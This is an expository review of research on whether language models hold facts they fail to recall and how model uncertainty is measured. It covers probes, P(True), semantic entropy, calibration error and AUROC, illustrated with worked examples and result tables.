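### The Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B gave these scores:

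| Answer | Correct | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
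| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. By probability, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except BMW, and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. With P(True), K rises to 5/8, because "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo" higher than two. "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", and a tie does not count. Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

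The user would see "BMW", a wrong answer with a probability of 76 percent. But the example is weaker evidence for a stored fact than the perfect score suggests. All of the probe's scores are below 0.5, so with a cutoff of 0.5 it would reject all six answers. The perfect score depends on a narrow margin between "Volvo" (0.080) and "BMW Group" (0.065). Both correct answers also contain "Volvo", a word from the question, so simply preferring answers with that word would score 8/8 too. A random order would put the two correct answers on top one time in fifteen.

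### What else the probe could detect

The wider result needs the same scrutiny, because a probe learns whatever separates correct from incorrect answers in its training examples, which may not be the fact itself.

The probe might detect whether the model is familiar with the subject. According to *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), models recognise a person or thing long before they have reliable facts about it. A probe that detected only this recognition could predict fairly well which questions a model will get right. Recognition wouldn't help it under the ranking definition, though, because all the candidates answer the same question about the same subject. This is an advantage of ranking over the more common practice of classifying statements one at a time.

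Another possibility is that the probe measures the probability the model assigns to an answer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) mentions this as a limitation of truth probes in general. The training examples in *Inside-Out* made this a real risk, because the correct example was always the model's greedy reply and the incorrect one came from sampling at a high temperature. But a probe that had learned only likelihood would rank answers much as the model's probabilities do, so it could not rank first an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples.

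It is harder to rule out that the probe relied on the form of the answers. To find correct training examples quickly, Gekhman and colleagues kept only greedy replies that exactly matched the database entry. The reference answers they later added to the lists came from the same database. The probe could therefore have learned to pick out the right answer by its resemblance to a database entry, which, for instance, tends to give a full official name ("Volvo Buses"). The researchers kept facts from the test questions out of the training examples, which prevents the probe from learning those facts but not the style. Training a second classifier on only the text of the answers would show how much the style contributes.

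*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports such a control on a different task, in which models wrote conclusions to logical arguments. A classifier that saw only ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness as well as a probe or better. But these models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. It is much harder to tell from the text whether the name of a spouse or record label is correct.

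Chance does not explain the result either. On the questions about spouses, the models produced roughly 220 different wrong answers per question, so a random ranking would put the one right answer first less than once in 200 questions.

Villuri and colleagues also question whether researchers need the hidden states. They gave small models a set of premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions did not follow, so its accuracy was 50 percent. A probe on its hidden states ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96 percent of the time, but comparing the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" did so 89 percent of the time. The model's "yes" scores were higher for valid conclusions, but "yes" was more probable than "no" for every conclusion. Requiring a higher score for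 "yes" raised accuracy to 81 percent. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage shrank to less than one percentage point.

A misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because raising every score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. It's also unclear how far results from a logic task, where the prompt contains all the information, apply to facts stored in the weights. Still, those results are a reason to test external scores thoroughly before concluding that knowledge is hidden. P(True) was the best external method in every comparison Gekhman and colleagues made, which suggests that models can often judge an answer better than they can produce it. That finding does not depend on the probe, and it is enough to make a wrong answer only weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

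### Held but not recalled

Calderon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from replies alone. Their collection, WikiProfile, contains the 2,150 Wikipedia facts described earlier. One is that bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. A model holds this fact if it can name Paterson when shown the original passage, and recalls it if it can name both Paterson and the band without the passage.

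They ran the recall questions both with and without letting the models reason first. This gives every fact one of five profiles, shown here as percentages for seven of the 13 models:

| Model | Not held, not recalled | Held, not recalled | Held, recalled directly | Held, recalled only with reasoning | Not held, answered with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
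| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma3-1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The strongest models held 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34 percent, and GPT-5.2 did somewhat worse on both counts. GPT-5 held about 88 percent of the facts it failed to recall without reasoning, so for these facts, its failures were usually failures of recall. Gemma3-1B, the smallest model, held few of the facts it failed on, so its failures usually meant that it lacked the fact.

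In the Gemma family, the share of facts that a model neither held nor recalled fell from 85 to 23 percent as the models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The share held but not recalled rose from 13 to about 32 percent. Larger models therefore store more facts, but they cannot produce many of the additional ones on demand.

Rare facts are especially hard to recall. The share of facts that Gemini-3-Pro held was only 5 percentage points lower for the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages than for the most-viewed fifth. But of the facts it held, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of those from the most-viewed pages and only 63.3 percent of those from the least-viewed. When a strong model gives a wrong answer about an obscure subject, it now seems that the model usually did learn the fact, at least if the subject has a Wikipedia page, though researchers have often taken such answers as a sign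 that it did not.

Reversing the question also makes recall harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it held when asked in the same direction as the original text and 74 percent when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one.

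A model could also pick the right band from four options by recalling each band's bassist and checking which one fits, which requires only the direct link. A correct choice therefore shows that the model has information that identifies the right band, but not necessarily that it has stored the reverse link. A wrong answer to the open question would not have revealed that information.

### Could the passage give the answer away?

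The 95 to 98 percent figure assumes that a model can complete a passage only if it holds the fact. But the passages have a median length of 100 words, and a capable model might infer the answer from them. Calderon and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro to select answers that were hard to guess. That works well for Bobby Paterson, whose name can't be inferred from the passage. It may work less well for other answers. One of their example questions asks what condition stopped Erika Nordby's heart for two hours before she was revived, and a well-read person could guess hypothermia.

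Some evidence suggests that inference plays a limited role. Gemma3-1B held only 14 percent of the facts, so most passages did not make the answer obvious. The strongest models, with reasoning switched off, held nearly all the facts even under a much stricter rule that required almost every reply to be correct, so occasional lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation.

None of this rules out educated guesses, which tend to be consistent and to improve with model size. The small difference between popular and rare pages could mean that the models have stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but guessing from context could also explain it, because how much a passage helps does not depend on how many people have viewed the page. A better control would be passages of the same kind about events after a model's training data ended, where any success would have to come from the context.

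Even a fairly large error would not overturn the main finding. Suppose a tenth of the facts GPT-5 appeared to hold were inferred from the passage, and it recalled none of these without reasoning. It would still hold about 63 percent of the facts it failed to recall without reasoning, instead of 88 percent.

### Reasoning as an aid to recall

If a model fails to recall a fact it holds, letting it write out its reasoning first often helps. Models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they held but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20 percent of those they did not hold. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It improved Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, and GPT-5's by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

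It's not obvious why reasoning should help a model say where Oasis first played, since the question doesn't take several steps of logic. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Reasoning might make replies more varied, so that a right one turns up more often. It might let the model derive the answer from other facts. Or it might bring up related material that helps the model retrieve the fact, as when someone remembers a name by thinking about where they heard it.

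They rule out variety as the main cause for models trained to reason, because reasoning made these models more consistently correct. But when prompted to reason, the Gemma models, which had no such training, became more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts and less likely to do so nearly every time, as expected from greater variety.

It is harder to tell whether the model derived the answer or retrieved it. A model could reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there that hosted new bands, and so arrive at the right venue without having stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues prefer retrieval because it is the simpler explanation for such direct facts, and because reasoning helped much more when the model held the fact. But as they acknowledge, a model that lacks a fact is also more likely to lack the related facts it would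 need to derive it. A right answer after reasoning therefore shows that the model could do better than its earlier wrong answer, but does not quite show that the fact was in the weights.

### The rewording test

Researchers cannot always obtain the original passage or the hidden states. An easier check is to reword the question and ask again. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reports that few researchers do this before deciding that a model lacks the knowledge. It reviewed 91 papers on hallucination, the usual term for false statements by language models. About 15 percent concluded that models needed outside knowledge to correct the errors, but most of these had not tested whether a change of wording would correct them.

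Kim and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again with up to 30 rewordings that added no hints. They also varied the instructions and the decoding settings. They then gave each question one of three labels:

- *Semantic illusion*, if at least one attempt produced the right answer. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark.
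- *Expressed uncertainty*, if no attempt produced the right answer but the model said at least once that it was unsure.
- *Confabulation*, if every attempt produced a wrong answer with no admission of doubt.

For the last two labels, the right answer appears inaccessible in the test. Adding rewordings can only shrink this group, because one right answer permanently removes a question from it, even if later answers are wrong. The group's size is therefore an upper limit on the number of right answers that are truly out of reach, and a tester who stops early will overestimate that number.

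Labels based on about ten rewordings agreed well with those based on all 30 (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.8). Further rewordings of the same sort therefore change the labels little, but a quite different kind of prompt, such as the passages in WikiProfile, might still get a correct answer.

The test used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with trivia questions and short factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62 percent of the wrongly answered questions were semantic illusions, 36 percent were confabulations and 2 percent were expressed uncertainty. The researchers then added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Confabulations fell to 4 percent and expressed uncertainty rose to 32 percent, while semantic illusions barely changed, at 64 percent. The added instruction mostly changed how the models failed,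 since the share of questions with no right answer only fell from 38 percent to 36 percent.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Calderon and colleagues, who compared two phrasings of each question and found no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates, which stay the same if a new phrasing helps a model with some facts and hurts it with as many others. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions the model had already got wrong, where a change of wording could only help, and gave it many more chances to answer correctly.

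### Success by luck

With so many chances, some of the right answers may be luck. If a model has a chance *g* of guessing correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

The full test combined 30 rewordings with three instructions and five decoding settings, for a total of 450 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 1 in 500 chance of answering correctly each time would succeed at least once 59 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a model that repeats the same wrong answer has fewer real chances to succeed. Still, the large number of attempts that helps the test avoid wrongly concluding that a model lacks a fact also makes it prone to wrongly concluding that the model holds one.

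Kim and colleagues checked whether their rewordings gave the answer away, and found that on average they barely changed the probability of the right answer. This addresses hints, but the models could still have guessed correctly by luck. The models' success rates are more useful for judging that. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17 percent of the rewordings correctly and Llama 13 percent, or about five and four out of 30. A blind guesser with a 1-in-50 chance on each try would get five or more right only about three times in 10,000. However, a model choosing at random among six plausible answers would average five. And since these are medians, half of the semantic illusions had lower rates, some perhaps with only a single success.

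The labels help predict which correction methods will work. Methods based on uncertainty fixed about 30 percent of semantic illusions but only 4 percent of confabulations. Only methods that supplied outside knowledge fixed a substantial share of confabulations, about 20 percent. This fits the idea that the model can reach the right answer without outside help for semantic illusions but not for confabulations. The evidence is not conclusive, because a second attempt will also sometimes correct an answer that depends on luck.

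A single success should therefore count for little unless the answer is hard to guess. It is better to report the share of attempts that succeeded and compare it with the share for similar questions about invented subjects. Two correct birthdays in 30 attempts would be hard to explain unless the model had stored the fact, but ten correct countries of birth might not be enough to show that it had.

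### Which wrong answers uncertainty methods flag

It would be convenient if measured uncertainty could sort the wrong answers, with high uncertainty marking the facts that a model lacks. Kim and colleagues tested seven detection methods based on uncertainty, which saw only the original question and not the rewordings or labels. On average, the methods missed these shares of the wrong answers:

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
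|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| With an invitation to say "I don't know" | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The methods were best at flagging questions on which the model's answers sometimes express doubt. They flagged confabulations and semantic illusions about equally often under the first set of instructions, so a flag is weak evidence of whether the model can produce the right answer. They flagged about 64 percent of the semantic illusions, even though the model could answer those questions correctly under some wording.

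When the model was invited to decline, the few remaining confabulations were answers it asserted under every wording. On average, the uncertainty quantification methods missed about half of these, though results varied widely between methods. A model can therefore lack a fact and still show low measured uncertainty. Methods that relied on the model's own statements of doubt did worst on confabulations, which contain no such statements, and methods that used its internal states did best.

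## How uncertainty is measured

The detection methods that missed about half of those confabulations measure uncertainty in different ways. None of them uses the correct answer to the question being tested, though some first need the correct answers to other questions.

### The probability of one answer

The simplest measure is the probability of one whole reply, which is the product of its token probabilities. Programs usually add the logarithms instead, which ranks replies in the same order. This takes almost no extra computation, because the program already computes the token probabilities when it generates the reply. However, long replies tend to score lower than short ones. Suppose a model replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra". It gives "The" a probability of only 0.3, because it could have started in many other ways, each of the next four words 0.95, and "Canberra" 0.7. The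 whole reply then has a probability of about 0.17.

Researchers often correct for length by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens. Here this gives an average token probability of 0.75 (a geometric mean). Perplexity, another common score, is one divided by that average. Both 0.17 and 0.75 differ from the probability the model gave to the only word that matters, which was 0.7. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) that dividing by length amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. That may be wrong for trivia questions, whose right answers are usually short.

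### Agreement and entropy

Another approach is to ask the same question several times. Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" five times, "Canberra, Australia" twice, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of replies that give the most common answer, which is 0.5 if a program compares the exact text and 0.7 if it treats the two versions of Canberra as one answer. This measure needs only the replies, so it works for commercial models that do not reveal their probabilities.

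Entropy takes all the answers into account. If the answers have proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero if all the replies agree. For ten replies it is highest, at ln 10 or 2.30, if they all differ. The unit is the nat, which simply means that the formula uses natural logarithms. Counting each wording separately, the Canberra replies have an entropy of

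−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.22 nats

This overstates the uncertainty, since "Canberra" and "Canberra, Australia" are the same answer. Merging them leaves proportions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats

The second figure is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced. To compute it, a program samples replies, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. Two replies go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Kuhn and colleagues had a small language model decide this, and its decisions matched their own for 92.7 percent of 300 replies to trivia questions.

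Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, generated ten replies per question and used a larger model, GPT-3.5, to compare their meanings. They calculated the proportions in two ways. The standard version adds up the probabilities of the replies in each group, then rescales the totals to sum to one. The discrete version counts the replies in each group, as in the Canberra example, and performed about as well.

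Grouping replies by meaning can overstate a model's uncertainty. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some replies were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The program put them in different groups because the year does not imply the day, so it measured uncertainty where there was probably none.

The measured entropy also depends on the sampling. A model that gives one answer with a probability of 0.8 will give it ten times in a row about 11 percent of the time, and the measured entropy will then be zero. Ten replies can never show an entropy above 2.30, even if the model is choosing evenly among 20 answers (a true entropy of 3.00). Temperature matters even more. If the three cities were single tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would change these to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and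 the entropy would fall from 0.80 to 0.35 even though the model was the same. Entropies are therefore comparable only if researchers used the same sampling settings.

### Swapping the labels

Suppose a second model answers "Sydney" five times, "Sydney, Australia" twice, "Canberra" twice and "Melbourne" once. After merging, the proportions are again 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is still 0.80, even though this model is usually wrong about the capital of Australia and the first is usually right.

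The entropy formula uses only the proportions of the answers, so swapping which answer has which proportion doesn't change the result. Entropy alone therefore can't show which answer a model favours or whether that answer is true, even with more samples or better grouping. Reading the replies would show that the second model favours Sydney, but someone who didn't know Australia's capital still couldn't tell which model was right.

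To get from "the model is certain" to "the model holds the fact", a researcher needs three further premises:

- The measurement reflects how the model ordinarily answers, without outside help. This requires enough samples, correct grouping and a suitable temperature.
- The model favours the answer because of something it has learned about the subject, and would not give the same answer for any subject with a similar name.
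- The favoured answer is true.

Careful sampling can support the premise about measurement, and questions about invented subjects can test whether the answer comes from a cue. But only information from outside the model can establish that the answer is true. According to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), agreement is still a useful sign of truth only if right answers gather in one group while wrong answers scatter. The model that favours Sydney violates this condition because its wrong answers gather in one group.

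Inferring that a model lacks a fact because it is uncertain also assumes that a model holding a fact will usually give it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They sampled 200 answers to each question and found that entropy was lower, on average, for trivia questions the model got right. But on programming problems, entropy became a worse guide as models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs. They concluded that entropy is not a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer.

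That objection is weaker for a question with a single right answer, such as what a country's capital is. It does apply to a request like "Name a city in Australia", which a model could answer correctly in ten different ways. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from the question aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from missing information epistemic. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that token probabilities cannot separate the two.

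### Calibration and AUROC

A model's certainty may still be a good guide, on average, to whether its answers are true. Researchers test this on questions whose answers they know, using two kinds of score.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is right on about 70 percent of the questions for which its confidence is 0.7. The share of replies in the largest group (0.7 in the Canberra example) can be calibrated, but entropy can't be calibrated directly because it is not a probability.

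The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A program sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80 right, and another 100 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 65 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.075.

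AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with 0.8 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in four of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.67. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

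A model can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If it is right on 70 percent of questions and reports a confidence of 0.7 for every one, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5. If it reports 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one, its AUROC is 1 but its calibration is poor. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both.

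AUROC resembles K, the ranking measure from *Inside-Out*, but it usually compares answers to different questions, so an uncertainty measure can score well just by detecting easy questions or familiar subjects. These tests also count an answer as wrong when the model holds the fact but fails to recall it. A high AUROC therefore shows that the measure predicts correct answers, which is not quite the same as predicting held facts.

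Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from 2023 and five collections of questions. The AUROC averaged 0.790, which means that in about four out of five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer had lower entropy. Entropy without merging averaged 0.691, which supports merging.

### Asking the model

P(True), the best external score in *Inside-Out*, comes from Kadavath and colleagues. They showed the model a question, a proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and recorded the probability it assigned to (A). P(True) worked better on short-answer tasks if the prompt also listed five of the model's sampled answers for comparison. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to stay near 0.5 and was poorly calibrated. Adding 20 examples, each labelled true or false, greatly improved calibration.

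Swapping the labels can change P(True), because it is the probability the model assigns to a particular answer being true. A model might assign 0.9 to Canberra and 0.2 to Sydney, even if it generated "Sydney" more often. But P(True) comes from the same weights as the answer, so a model that has learned a falsehood may well assign it a high P(True). In the comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698 and seemed to improve with model size.

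An even simpler method is stated confidence, where the model writes a percentage or chooses a phrase such as "somewhat high". This takes only a few extra tokens and no access to probabilities. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), tested it on 7,227 trivia questions, of which Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5 percent correctly. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, about the same as the 0.76 for token probabilities, and was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.13 against 0.20.

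Stated confidence and token probabilities seem to contain different information. Kumaran and colleagues showed the model its own answers and asked whether each was correct. It accepted 98 percent of its right answers but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, stated confidence predicted fairly well which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.74), while token probabilities did no better than chance.

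The results of both ways of asking depend on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense placed the same answer in either the model's turn of a conversation or the user's. When the answer appeared to be the model's own, P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average, and confidence stated as a phrase was 27 points higher. They tested every option of each multiple-choice question, right or wrong, so the difference cannot come from the model choosing better answers. Calibration generally improved when the answer was presented as the user's.

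### Training a classifier to predict success

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and graded them. If 20 were right, for example, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole model to predict the label.

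On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. It did worse on some other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on filling in the last word of a passage. Training on a wider range of tasks raised those two scores to 0.881 and 0.853, so narrow training data caused much of the weakness.

It is less clear that P(IK) measures what a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors for two models, A and B, and looked at trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's P(IK) was higher on average for the questions it got right, but the differences were small, so P(IK) probably depended largely on how hard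 a question is for models in general.

P(IK) can also rise for reasons unrelated to parametric memory. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) was 18 percent. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78 percent. The increase is appropriate for predicting whether the model will answer correctly, but a researcher testing what the weights store has to leave such material out of the prompt. P(IK) also includes the chance of a lucky guess. If a model asked for a composite number up to 100 picks a number in that range at random, it will be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be about 75 percent.

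A probe is a cheaper version of the same idea, because it leaves the model unchanged. The researcher records a list of numbers **h** from the hidden states and fits a weight for each, usually by logistic regression:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + b))

Here **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) describes two versions. One uses the hidden state after the answer, and the other uses the hidden state after the question, before the model starts answering.

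*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of internal signal on seven sets of questions. Linear probes on ordinary hidden states or on attention (a record of which earlier tokens the model draws on) were among the best when the training and test questions came from the same collection. They improved only modestly with more than 128 to 256 labelled examples. Their performance fell on a different collection, and fell further on a different type of task, such as multiple choice instead of short answers. Performance fell less with more compact signals, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. An embedding-based classifier in Farquhar and colleagues' study had a similar weakness, so a good result on one set of facts is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

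Strong models may make too few errors for a probe to learn to recognise them. Hager and colleagues tried to solve this by damaging a copy of the model, either by adding random noise or by training it to forget easy science questions. They then trained a probe on the copy's hidden states. When applied to the original model, this probe was better calibrated on hard questions than one trained on the undamaged model.

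Probes may also detect information that the model does not express. Kumaran and colleagues looked at wrong answers that Gemma changed on a second attempt and tried to predict which of the new answers would be right. Token probabilities and stated confidence did not help. A probe on the hidden state just after the first answer had an AUROC of 0.61, which is modest but suggests that the state contains some information about whether the model can reach the right answer.

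Ye and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of right and wrong answers and reported its average score for the right answers to new questions. This method requires the reference answer even at test time, so it is closer to answer checking than to measuring uncertainty in the sense used here. A probe that gives high scores to everything would also have a high average, so the average is informative only alongside the scores for wrong answers.

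### Scores before the answer

P(IK) and some probes produce a score before the model generates anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues tested such probes in *No Answer Needed* (2025), on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia also predicted whether the models would answer other sets of factual questions correctly, and did so better than the models' stated confidence.

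In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, de Melo and colleagues measured uncertainty without any training. They asked a model whether it could answer a question accurately and recorded the probability of "Yes" as opposed to "No", which they call P(YES). Their improved measure, Internal Confidence, averages P(YES) over several layers and token positions, giving the most weight to the last layer and the last token. On trivia questions its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.72 for three models, which is better than chance. Given one question the model can answer and one it can't, the measure would still rank them in the wrong order roughly three times in ten.

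The main advantage of Internal Confidence is its speed. On mathematics problems with long answers, it took 0.3 seconds per question, compared with 22 seconds for P(True) and 152 seconds for semantic entropy. Its AUROC (0.668) was also higher than that of P(True) (0.652) and semantic entropy (0.600), though the probability of the whole answer did slightly better (0.685). The time saved would be much smaller for one-word answers. Semantic entropy's lower AUROC here also shows that its advantage in Farquhar and colleagues' tests does not extend to every model and task.

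| Measure | Input | Output | Cost beyond one answer | Known answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | one reply with its token probabilities | probability or average log-probability | almost none | no |
| Agreement | several replies | share of the most common answer | generating the extra replies | no |
| Entropy | several replies | number from zero upwards | generating the extra replies | no |
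| Semantic entropy | several replies | number from zero upwards | extra replies and comparisons of meaning | no |
| P(True) | question and proposed answer | probability | one more prompt, plus any comparison samples | only for worked examples |
| Stated confidence | question and answer | percentage or phrase | a few tokens | no |
| P(IK) | question | probability | training the model, then very little | yes, for training |
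| Probe | hidden states | probability | training a small classifier, then very little | yes, for training |
| P(YES), Internal Confidence | question | score from 0 to 1 | one pass over the question | no |

### Pre-trained and further-trained models

The results also depend on how developers trained the model. After pre-training, most developers train a model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after this stage on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, using the probabilities of the answer letters as confidence:

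| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. The average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the increase came from the training, and only about 0.03 came from presenting the questions as a conversation.

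In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues explain why pre-training should tend to produce calibrated models. Suppose that on some group of questions a pre-trained model favours one answer with 70 percent confidence but is right only 60 percent of the time. Moving some probability away from the favoured answers would make the model fit the correct answers better. Pre-training rewards better fit, so it should tend to remove such gaps. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve its fit.

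The researchers assume, but do not prove, that real training finds these adjustments. They expect it to when the model can predict, before its first word, how its answers will be distributed. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for a multi-step mathematics problem. The argument also applies only to questions like those in the training data, and it gives no guarantee for any single answer.

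More than 650 experiments tested the idea, sampling 50 replies per question and merging those with the same meaning. Nearly all the pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Models given further training were often overconfident. Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration on mathematics problems, but it made the pre-trained models underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, yet more of the replies differed from it than that accuracy warranted.

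Calibration depends on the type of further training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. A version trained to imitate example replies stayed fairly well calibrated, which fits the theory, because imitation uses the same kind of objective as pre-training. Calibration became much worse after training on people's preferences between pairs of replies. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also attributes poor calibration to how most benchmarks are scored. Because "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, developers who train for high scores end up rewarding confident guesses.

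A model's confidence can be useful even when it is poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of a model trained on human preferences, which suggests that the training had mainly made its probabilities too extreme. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further reinforcement learning barely changed a Qwen3 model's AUROC, from 0.806 to 0.809. But the model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show what the first round did.

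*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) measured a model's confidence before it began to reason about mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, the AUROC averaged 0.32 over four benchmarks, below the 0.5 expected from random scores. This may be weak evidence about recalling facts, since the model had not yet worked out an answer. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the conversational version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to the wording of a question than the pre-trained version, so a measurement from one wording is less dependable for the conversational version. A confidence of 0.9 from a current assistant therefore can't be read as a 90 percent chance of being right until someone has checked that assistant on similar questions.

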